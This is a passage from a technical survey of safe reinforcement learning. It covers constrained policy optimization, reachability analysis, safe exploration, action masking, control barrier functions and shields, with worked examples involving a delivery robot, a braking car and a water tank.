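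The paper acknowledges that its experiments did not use the number of episodes or the step sizes that its theory requires, and that the researchers have no tight estimates of the biases. It also notes that the training for crawling tightened the height limit in stages, which the analysis does not directly cover.

#### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses learning on the real system, where an unsafe policy does damage. The agent does not know how the system responds to its actions, so it randomly draws a finite set of candidate models. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened budget in every candidate model. If one of the candidates is close enough to the real system, the policy stays within budget there too. New data then reduce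 how much the candidates can differ.

The method also makes exploration a constraint by requiring each policy to visit states and actions about which the model is still sufficiently uncertain. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy. The paper proves that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among the safe policies the agent can reach gradually from its starting point.

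The guarantee depends on prior knowledge, as it does for Li and colleagues. At least one policy must be strictly within budget in every environment that the agent's initial model allows. The proof also requires a very accurate candidate model, because the tightening grows with the square of the episode length. With 100 steps, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, a tightening of 1 requires a candidate that matches the real system to within 0.000005 everywhere. The number of candidates needed to find such a match grows exponentially with the number of state variables, though the researchers report that far fewer were enough in practice.

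They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart from a hanging start. The method met the budget at every iteration and came close to the best reward. A version that checked the budget only against the average model exceeded it in both tasks, which suggests that the agent has to account for its own uncertainty.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The car began with a policy learned from recorded drives and continued to learn on the track. It improved its reward and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. These results come from three training runs, which used neural networks in place of the statistical model the proof assumes.

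The method needs someone to reset the system after each episode, which is difficult outside a laboratory. The researchers suggest future work on learning without resets and on limits on every state.

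## Training a policy to respect a limit in every state

A limit at every step gives a learner many constraints instead of one. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) count one constraint for each transition and estimate that the computation needed to solve the problem directly grows almost as fast as the cube of the episode length. Methods that build the limit into training therefore reduce these constraints to a quantity that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can estimate.

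### Tracking the largest cost so far

If the largest cost in an episode is within the limit, so is every other cost. A maximum does not add up step by step as a total does, but its increases do. The method of Zhao and colleagues, SCPO, adds a variable $M_t$ to the state, which records the largest cost so far, and replaces each step's cost with the amount by which it raises the record:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0)$$

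If the costs in an episode are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, the increases $D_t$ in the largest cost so far are 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the largest cost in the episode. SCPO can therefore limit the expected worst cost of an episode, $J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t D_t]\le w$, with the method that CPO uses for a budget on expected total cost.

A limit on the expected worst cost in an episode is stricter than a limit on the average cost at each step, although Zhao and colleagues present the first as a rewriting of the second. Suppose the delivery robot has a 2.5% chance of being too close to someone at each step, independent of earlier steps. Its average cost at each step is 0.025, but almost every 1,000-step episode contains a violation, so its expected worst cost is almost 1.

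When costs are 0 or 1, the record works like a flag that counts only the first violation, so the limit $w$ is exactly a chance constraint with $\delta=w$.

With graded costs, the constraint is still an average over episodes. Suppose the cost is how far, in metres, the robot intrudes into the one-metre zone around a person, and $w=0.2$. A robot that intrudes a full metre in one episode out of five, and not at all in the others, has an expected worst cost of 0.2 and complies. The paper acknowledges that its results hold only in expectation and that violations remain possible in deployment, and it recommends adding an explicit safety monitor in critical applications. Its successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, aims for a limit that holds with high probability.

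Each SCPO update solves a problem like CPO's, with a trust region of size $\delta$ and the constraint

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\bar d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_D(\hat s,a)\big]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\;\le\; w$$

Here $\hat s$ is the state with the record added, $\bar d^{\pi_k}$ counts the old policy's visits to each such state, $A_D$ is the advantage for the increases, $H$ is the episode length, and $\epsilon_D$ is the new policy's largest average advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The last term covers the error from using the old policy's states. If an update satisfies the inequality exactly, the new policy's expected worst cost is at most $w$. In the experiments, $H=1000$ and $\delta=0.02$, so the last term is about $200\,\epsilon_D$ and the guarantee requires a very small $\epsilon_D$.

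The experiments set the limit to 0, so the inequality cannot be satisfied whenever the last term is positive and the rest of the left-hand side does not offset it. In that case, the algorithm's line search uses a simpler test and accepts a step if the predicted worst cost does not rise.

The increases are also hard to learn from. Once an episode has reached its largest cost, all later increases are zero, so most of the training targets for a network that predicts future increases are zero. SCPO discards zero targets until there are as many as nonzero ones. In a test with a simulated drone, this raised reward and brought the cost close to zero, while duplicating the nonzero targets did not help.

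Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods on 14 tasks built on Safety Gym, in which robots had to reach a goal. Hazards cost the depth of the intrusion and pillars cost 1 per step of contact. The table gives the mean total cost per episode at the end of training, averaged over two random seeds:

| Task | No constraint (TRPO) | Lagrangian | CPO | Feasible Actor-Critic | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
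| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.294 | 0.482 | 0.143 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.481 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.426 | 0.259 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.456 | 0.196 | 0.694 | 0.107 | 0.048 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.055 |

SCPO had the lowest cost in 12 of the 14 tasks, usually with similar reward. In the other two, both with the drone, a method that corrects each action had a lower cost.

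Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the baselines' use of cumulative cost. However, every method had a limit of 0, and when costs are nonnegative, limiting the expected total to 0 allows exactly the same policies as limiting the expected worst cost to 0. The advantage must therefore come from how the methods learn. SCPO may do better because it does not discount the increases, so a violation late in the episode counts in full.

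Limiting only the worst step can still leave the total cost high. With a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several baselines. The SCPO paper attributes this to detours around hazards, which made episodes longer.

### A price for each state

The Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the whole task. *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives each starting state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, to match its separate limit on expected future cost from each state. A neural network stores the multipliers, because a continuous task has infinitely many states. The policy and the network then take turns to improve

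$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-V(s)+\lambda(s)\,(V_c(s)-d)\big]$$

where $V(s)$ and $V_c(s)$ are the expected future reward and cost from $s$. Training changes the policy to lower this quantity and the multipliers to raise it.

The delivery robot averaged 5 steps too close when it started from the loading dock and 45 when it started from the canteen. The overall average is 25, equal to the budget, so a single multiplier does not change. With separate multipliers and a step size of 0.004, the one for the canteen rises by 0.08 per update, while the one for the dock stays at zero. The robot therefore becomes more careful only on trips from the canteen.

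Suppose the canteen is so crowded that no policy can average fewer than 30 steps too close. The excess is always at least 5, so the multiplier rises by at least 0.02 at every update, without bound. Ma and colleagues classify states by how the multiplier behaves. A multiplier of zero means the limit does not affect the policy in that state, a finite positive one means the state is at the edge of what is feasible, and one that grows without bound means no policy can meet the limit from that state.

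A program needs a finite threshold above which it treats a multiplier as infinite. The paper uses 2, chosen from the scale of the reward and cost estimates. The proof shows only that the multiplier grows without bound in infeasible states. It also grows for a while in states where a safe policy exists but training has not yet found it, so the threshold can wrongly mark these states as infeasible.

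As the multiplier rises, the reward matters less, until the policy simply minimizes cost. In one simulated episode, moving blocks hemmed in the agent and its multiplier exceeded the threshold. The agent turned away and waited. When a block moved, the multiplier fell, and the agent went around the remaining obstacles to its goal.

In two Safety Gym tasks, the limit was that at most 10% of steps could be dangerous. Ma and colleagues counted the test episodes, out of 100, in which the agent exceeded that rate:

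| Method | Point robot: mean dangerous steps | Point robot: episodes over 10% | Car robot: mean dangerous steps | Car robot: episodes over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 6.4% | 3 | 6.1% | 8 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 10.5% | 52 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 11.1% | 66 | 9.8% | 47 |
| CPO | 13.2% | 73 | 16.7% | 77 |

In the car task, the PPO agent met the limit on average but exceeded it in almost half of its episodes. Feasible Actor-Critic earned less reward than PPO in both tasks (7.5 against 11.0 in the car task).

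In three tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, it earned the most reward of the four methods. The paper proves that if every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average. The average limit therefore allows every such policy and possibly better ones, so its best reward is at least as high. The paper also gives a theorem that the limit on each state earns at least as much as a limit on the average. Both results can hold only where the best rewards are equal, so the higher rewards in the experiments must come from better training.

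### The worst violation still to come

Reachability analysis, a technique from control engineering, asks how bad the worst future moment must be. Let $h(s)$ be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The value of a state is the worst $h$ the agent will meet from there if it does everything it can to keep that worst moment mild:

$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

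If $V_h(s)\le0$, some policy stays safe for ever. If $V_h(s)>0$, a violation is certain, even if the agent is safe at the moment. When actions have predictable results, the value obeys a recursion much like the one for reward, with a maximum in place of a sum:

$$V_h(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_a V_h(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to.

Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a closed glass door with $x$ free cells in between. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and then it moves at the new speed. Hitting the door is the only unsafe event, so $h=1$ there and $h=-1$ everywhere else.

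The computation starts with every free cell marked safe. The first pass finds the states from which every action hits the door. At speed 2 the robot can slow only to 1, so it moves at least one cell and crashes if there are no free cells before the door. At speed 3 it moves at least two cells, so it crashes with zero or one free cell.

The second pass finds one more state. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking takes the robot to speed 2 with no free cells, which the first pass marked as lost, and any other choice hits the door at once. A third pass changes nothing:

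| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Lost, pass 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Lost, pass 1 | Lost, pass 1 | Lost, pass 2 | Safe |

The robot has not touched anything in the four lost states, so a cost for hitting the door would be zero there. A limit on the current cost alone would therefore let the robot enter them. The recursion shows that at speed $v$ the robot needs $v(v-1)/2$ free cells to avoid hitting the door, or 3 at top speed.

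A graded $h$ also helps the policy choose actions when it can no longer avoid a violation. If $h$ is the speed at impact, the value at speed 3 with two free cells is 1, because the robot can brake twice before it hits the door. With one free cell, the value is 2. The policy that achieves these values brakes as hard as possible, whereas a 0/1 measure scores gentle and hard crashes the same.

Learning algorithms use a discounted version of the recursion, which Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, write as

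$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

The discount guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single answer, but it can also make the algorithm label a state safe when a distant crash is unavoidable. With the same $h$ of $1$ and $-1$, a state $n$ steps from an unavoidable crash has the value $2\gamma^n-1$. This is negative, meaning safe, once $n$ reaches 69 for $\gamma=0.99$ or 7 for $\gamma=0.9$. The corresponding theorem in the paper requires $\gamma$ to be large enough.

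Random events cause a similar problem. A network trained on sampled transitions learns the average of the right-hand side over next states. If an action makes a crash inevitable 10% of the time and leads to lasting safety otherwise, that average is about $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The action therefore looks safe, and the strict constraint again becomes a constraint on an average. RESPO, a 2023 reachability method by Milan Ganai and co-authors, was designed for random environments.

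### When the data contain no violations

A learner also needs examples of violations to find the lost states, but careful operators avoid violations. Xue and colleagues consider robots whose supervisors stop them just before a collision. The recorded data then include lost states, but no episode continues to the crash that would identify them as lost. In the grid above, $h$ would be $-1$ in every recorded state, so the recursion would mark them all as safe.

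Their method, PROCO, fills the gap with a written description of the constraint and simulated experience. A large language model, instructed to err on the side of caution, turns the description into a program that assigns costs. If recorded violations exist, the program must flag every transition in a set of at most 100 of them. It must also flag neither too many nor too few of the safe transitions. If it fails, the language model receives feedback and tries again. PROCO then learns several models of the environment from the data and uses them to simulate short continuations of recorded episodes, with some noise in the actions. It keeps the continuations that end in a violation and applies the recursion to them, using the worst prediction of any model.

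The cautious cost function keeps the simulations short, which gives the models' errors less time to build up. At speed 3 with two free cells in front of the door, the robot is two steps from a crash. If the program also flags a speed of 2 with no free cells, the robot is only one step from a flagged state.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and trained them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from which they had removed the unsafe data. FISOR, one of the three, already uses reachability. Rewards are scaled to the range in the data, and costs are divided by 10:

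| Method | Reward, alone | Cost, alone | Safe tasks, alone | Reward, with PROCO | Cost, with PROCO | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

Costs fell sharply, and so did rewards. The paper frames the task as having hard constraints, but it counts a policy as safe if its scaled mean cost is at most 1, which allows an average of 10 costly steps per episode. FISOR with PROCO averaged about 6 costly steps. The results therefore show much smaller violations, but the measure cannot show whether any policy avoided them altogether.

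PROCO's classification of states agreed well with that of a FISOR model trained on plenty of unsafe data. It almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR model classified it as one where a violation was unavoidable. PROCO's advantage shrank as the researchers put violations back into the training data. With all of them restored, adding PROCO lowered both cost and reward.

### Reducing cost to zero without giving up the task

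When violations can be simulated, a designer can train directly under a zero budget, which is equivalent to forbidding any costly step. Standard methods do poorly here. The Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because no policy has a cost below zero, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) illustrate a different problem with CPO through a small example in *SB-TRPO*.

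An agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action may incur a cost and another is harmless. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. A policy that starts by choosing at random incurs some cost, and CPO updates it to reduce that cost as fast as possible. Entering the state more often would raise the cost while the policy still has any chance of taking the harmful action, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. If that probability starts at 50%, the agent can never earn more than half of the best reward.

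SB-TRPO asks each update for only part of the possible reduction in cost. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy in the trust region can achieve. The new policy maximizes reward subject to

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big)$$

where $\beta$, the safety bias, is between 0 and 1. Suppose the mean cost is 35 and the trust region allows a reduction to 29.3. With $\beta=0.75$ the new policy must get down to about 30.7, and can use the rest of its freedom to earn reward. With $\beta=1$ the rule is the same as CPO's.

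For a finite Markov decision process and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the expected cost converges to the lowest achievable value for any $\beta$ above 0. If $\beta$ is also below 1, the reward converges to the best among policies with that lowest cost. Because the practical algorithm cannot solve the update exactly, it computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to meet the required cost reduction. If the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 6, the required reduction at $\beta=0.75$ is $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$, and the mixture is about 81% cost step and 19% reward step.

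For this version, the paper guarantees only that a small enough step lowers cost and does not lower reward when the two goals do not conflict. Neither guarantee makes training safe. The method assumes that training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm.

The researchers tested it on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds each. They reported the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe reward" that counts an episode's reward as zero if it contains one. Each cell below gives the share and then the safe reward:

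| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 7.5 |
| Point, push | 0.79 / 0.33 | 0.77 / −1.2 | 0.59 / −0.29 |
| Car, push | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.93 / −1.3 | 0.65 / −0.13 |
| Point, goal | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.47 / 1.3 |
| Car, goal | 0.66 / 1.4 | 0.82 / −0.73 | 0.45 / 1.2 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1.00 / 860 | 1.00 / 880 | 0.58 / 510 |
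| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.98 / 48 | 0.99 / −3.8 | 0.57 / 18 |

CPO was often safer, but mostly because its policies no longer attempted the task. SB-TRPO did the tasks but broke the constraint in about a third of episodes on the two goal tasks. Its mean cost for the point robot was 18, which is within the usual budget of 25, yet episodes with a violation contained about 56 costly steps on average. Wagner and colleagues note that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They suggest sparse costs and noisy gradients as partial causes and recommend safeguards at deployment.

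When given a limit of 15 instead of 0, the other methods became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

### Learning an unknown limit without breaking it

All the methods described so far learn from violations, either real or simulated. Some theorists study when an agent can avoid violations from the first episode without knowing the cost function. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) requires the cost at each step $t$ to stay within a limit $b_t$ that the agent learns only on reaching that step.

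No algorithm can keep an agent within the limit in every state during training without assumptions. If the agent can't infer the cost of one action from the cost of another, it can't tell whether an action is safe before trying it. The method therefore requires an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the cost and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$ that holds for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also requires that the best policy always stay below the limit by some amount $\zeta$. Finally, the agent must have an emergency stop that works in any state and returns it to the start, for use when no action is provably safe.

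The algorithm, MASE, allows only actions for which $\mu+\Gamma\le b_t$. If the limit is 0.5, it allows an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1 but not one with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.4, although the second is probably safer. The agent can use the second action only after data from similar actions have narrowed the margin.

If no action qualifies in the next state, MASE triggers the emergency stop and penalizes the action that led there. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin of error in that state. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2.5 when that margin is 0.4 and 20 when it is 0.05. Early stops, which may be unnecessary, therefore receive smaller penalties than well-founded ones. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

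Because the agent executes only actions that pass the test, it keeps every step of every episode within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee is much stronger than a bound on each policy's average cost, but it holds only if the margin of error is right. The paper describes obtaining such a margin for general problems as highly challenging.

The paper's theoretical results assume that cost and future reward are both simple functions of $d_\phi$ known features of the state and action. The paper describes this assumption as more general than the one in earlier work by Sanae Amani and co-authors, where transitions, rewards and costs are all linear in known features. An earlier algorithm of the same type needed known, deterministic transitions.

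The price appears in the regret. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the reward that MASE loses relative to the best safe policy is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{d_\phi^3\,(T-t^*)}$$

ignoring logarithms, but this counts only the episodes from $t^*$ onwards. Before that, the agent may have to avoid actions that the best policy needs, and the bound says nothing about how much reward it loses. The period ends once the margins of error are less than half of $\zeta$. Its length depends on two things:

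- **The safety margin.** When there is plenty of data in every direction, halving $\zeta$ roughly doubles $t^*$. A task whose best policy runs right up against the limit therefore takes longest to learn.
- **The coverage of the features.** If the agent's data never vary in some feature, the condition that defines $t^*$ is never met.

For Safety Gym, Wachi and colleagues replaced the known features with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the cost, and trained the policy with TRPO. The total cost of each episode had to be at most 20, which they turned into a per-step limit by tracking the remaining budget. In two tasks, MASE kept every episode's total within 20, both during and after training. CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded 20, and Sauté RL did so in some episodes.

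The per-step limit had little effect until late in an episode, because no step in these tasks can cost more than 1 and every action therefore passes the test while at least 1 unit of the budget remains. Once less than that remains, few actions can pass, and the emergency stop ends the episode before the agent exceeds the budget. After training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods, which the researchers attribute to stops that cut exploration short.

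A simulator can be reset after an emergency stop, but a delivery robot that stops in a corridor needs someone to fetch it. The paper acknowledges that human intervention can be too expensive, and it leaves training an agent to return to its starting point by itself to future work.

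## Blocking unsafe actions before they are executed

MASE checks each action before the agent takes it. A safety filter does this as a separate component between the policy and the environment, so it can also protect a policy that someone else has trained. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial for control engineers, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter as a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for what to do when the monitor rejects an action. The safety argument then has to cover only the filter, which can be far simpler than the policy.

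### Removing forbidden actions from the choice

If the agent picks from a short list of actions, the filter can remove the forbidden ones. A policy network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Before the softmax, an action mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as minus 100 million. The forbidden action's probability becomes practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they still add up to one.

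Many algorithms train a policy by raising the score of an action that led to a high reward and lowering the scores of the alternatives. They calculate these changes from the policy's own probabilities. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove that the calculation still works when a mask, a rule outside the network, has altered those probabilities. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are themselves a policy with a valid gradient.

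Suppose the delivery robot can go forward, left, right or stop, and all four actions have a score of 1. Someone is standing ahead, so the mask forbids going forward. The robot goes left and earns a reward of 1. With the numbers from the paper's example, the mask has these effects:

| | Forward (forbidden) | Left (chosen) | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
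| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without the mask | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The program has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that used the mask to choose actions but not to calculate updates. Its policy changed much more at each update, and on the largest of four maps the agent needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the updates also used the mask.

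Their experiments used a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources, and the masks removed moves that the game's rules made invalid. The usual alternative is to let the agent try invalid moves and penalize it for them. The agent reached a return of 40 on every map with the mask, but with the best of four penalties it reached 40 only on the smallest map and no more than 1 on the others, where nearly all random moves are invalid and the agent rarely found any reward. The mask made learning easier, but these results don't concern safety, because an invalid move in the game does no harm.

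### The car that can no longer stop

A mask that enforces a safety limit needs a rule for identifying unsafe actions, but the obvious rule can be useless. Suppose a car is 30 m from a wall, drives towards it at 20 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its control program chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the safety limit is that the car must never touch the wall.

A mask that checks only the car's next position allows every action, including acceleration, because the car will still be about 28 m from the wall after the next step. If the car keeps its speed, the mask blocks nothing until the car is 2 m away. But a car at 20 m/s needs $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ m to stop. At 20 m from the wall, the car has not broken any limit, but a crash is already unavoidable, and even full braking leaves an impact speed of 8.9 m/s.

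The filter therefore has to keep the car in the states from which it can still stop, which are those where

$$h=\text{distance}-\frac{v^2}{16}\;\ge\;0$$

Here $h$ is the distance that would be left after full braking. A positive $h$ means safe in this section, the reverse of the previous section's convention. At a distance of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s, $h$ is 5 m.

This formula is an instance of a general recipe in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre need not work from every state, since $h$ is negative wherever it fails. A different manoeuvre gives a different safe set. For example, a car 20 m from the wall may be safe because it can swerve, but the safe set for full braking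 would not include that state.

The reachability calculation in the previous section considers every manoeuvre, so it gives the largest possible safe set. In Wang and colleagues' example of a car on a race track, the safe set shrinks further from the edges as the car goes faster.

### Control barrier functions

The filter needs a rule that keeps $h$ from becoming negative. In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo proved that, under some conditions on the smoothness of $h$, a system that starts in the set where $h\ge0$ stays there exactly when $h$ is not falling at the boundary, where $h=0$. A set that a system never leaves once it starts inside is called forward invariant.

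Nagumo's condition says nothing about the interior, so a controller could approach the boundary at full speed and react only there. Ames and colleagues use a condition for the whole set. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, the available actions include at least one that satisfies

$$\dot h(s,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(s))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink fast while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets small, and may not shrink at all at the boundary. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always obeys the condition keeps the system in the safe set. Ames and colleagues also cite a converse for closed and bounded sets: if some controller can keep the system in the set, then $h$ meets the condition there for some $\alpha$. The condition therefore doesn't rule out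 any such set that a controller could have protected.

Reinforcement-learning agents usually act in discrete steps, for which the condition becomes

$$h(s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1$$

so that $h$ may lose at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its value in a step. The proof takes one line, which *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) writes out. Applying the condition $t$ times gives $h(s_t)\ge(1-\kappa)^t\,h(s_0)$, which cannot be negative if $h(s_0)$ is not. Smaller values of $\kappa$ keep the system further from the boundary, according to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

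With $\kappa=0.1$, the car's $h$ may fall from 5 to 4.5 in the next step. If the car brakes at $b$ m/s², its distance after the step is $28+0.005b$ and its speed is $20-0.1b$, so

$$h=28+0.005b-\frac{(20-0.1b)^2}{16}=3+0.255b-0.000625b^2$$

This is at least 4.5 if $b$ is at least 5.97. The filter thus requires braking of about 6 m/s² in a state where the next-position mask allows acceleration. The following table compares three rules at a speed of 20 m/s:

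| Rule for the next step | Allowed at 30 m | Allowed at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| The car must not have reached the wall | Any action | Any action |
| $h$ must not be negative ($\kappa=1$) | Acceleration of up to 11 m/s², or any braking | Nothing |
| $h$ may fall by at most 10% ($\kappa=0.1$) | Braking of about 6 m/s² or more | Nothing |

The second rule is safe in theory. If the policy never brakes on its own, the car coasts for two steps, brakes at about 4 m/s² for one, and then brakes at the full 8 m/s² until it stops right at the wall. The third rule makes the car brake from the start. The braking peaks at 7.2 m/s² after about two seconds, when the car is 3 m from the wall at 6.4 m/s, and then eases off. The car slows down earlier but always has some braking in reserve.

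Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off between filters that switch to a fallback policy only at the boundary and filters that correct actions gradually. Switching restricts the learned policy least in principle, but it can make the system jerk back and forth when that policy keeps steering toward the boundary.

### Changing the action as little as possible

The car has only one control, so the allowed action closest to what the policy wants is easy to find. With several controls, the filter solves an optimization problem at every step:

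$$\min_a\;\|a-a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha(h(s))$$

For many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then linear in $a$, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) mentions controllers based on such programmes that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. The discrete-time version usually loses this advantage, as Wang and colleagues note, because $h$ at the next step is generally not linear in the action.

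Suppose the delivery robot controls its velocity directly and must stay at least 1 m from people. Someone is standing 1.5 m straight ahead, so $h=0.5$, and with $\alpha(h)=h$ the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. The policy proposes 0.8 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. The quadratic programme returns 0.5 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. It doesn't change the sideways motion, because that motion doesn't bring the robot closer to the person at that instant. A filter that replaces rejected actions with a fixed fallback, such as a full stop, would have discarded the useful part of the action.

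The smallest change at each step is not always the best over the whole episode. If the person stays between the robot and its destination, and the policy always heads straight for the destination, the filter slows the robot to a stop a metre away, where it is safe but never delivers its parcel. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a worse case, in which the system returns to the unwanted resting point after a small push.

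### Shields computed from a specification

Some requirements depend on timing and past events as well as position. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program then uses the requirements to construct the filter, which they call a shield.

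Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not given the relationship between energy use and water level.

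The shield needs only a coarse model of the tank, which gives the ranges of inflow and outflow without any probabilities. The program combines this model with the specification into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the ranges allow, and the agent sets the valve. The program then finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

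The tank's game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, so the level can rise from 93 litres to 99, or from 94 to 100. A rule that checked only one second ahead would have let the agent open the valve at 97.

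Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Their proofs cover both shields that work as a mask, giving the agent a list of safe actions, and shields that check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

In a random environment, it may be impossible to rule out violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small simulated world where an agent walks on slippery ground near lava. One command in an ordinary training script generates a model of this world. Once, before training, a program calculates the lowest possible probability that the agent ends up in the lava. Agents then train behind shields with different thresholds on this probability.

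A threshold on each action's risk doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose the delivery robot comes to ten doorways. Passing each one carries a 5% chance that someone steps into its path, and the robot could take a safe detour instead. A shield with a 5% threshold lets the robot pass every doorway, because the robot could always take detours around the rest. If it passes all ten, it has about a 40% chance of at least one violation.

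### What the guarantee rests on

Wang and colleagues state that the system stays safe forever, however bad the policy is, if two conditions hold. The system must start inside the set that the fallback policy can protect, and the filter must reject every action that fails the monitor's test, which the fallback always passes. Meeting these conditions requires a correct model or a bound on its errors, a valid safe set, an available action at every step, and accurate sensing. Any of these can fail while the filter appears to work normally.

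#### The model

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 33.3 m to stop, so from 30 m a crash is already certain, at a speed of at least 6.3 m/s. The filter still calculates a margin of $h=5$ m. Its first correction looks normal because it requires braking at about 6 m/s², which the car can do. The error appears only in later steps, when the car slows less than the filter requires.

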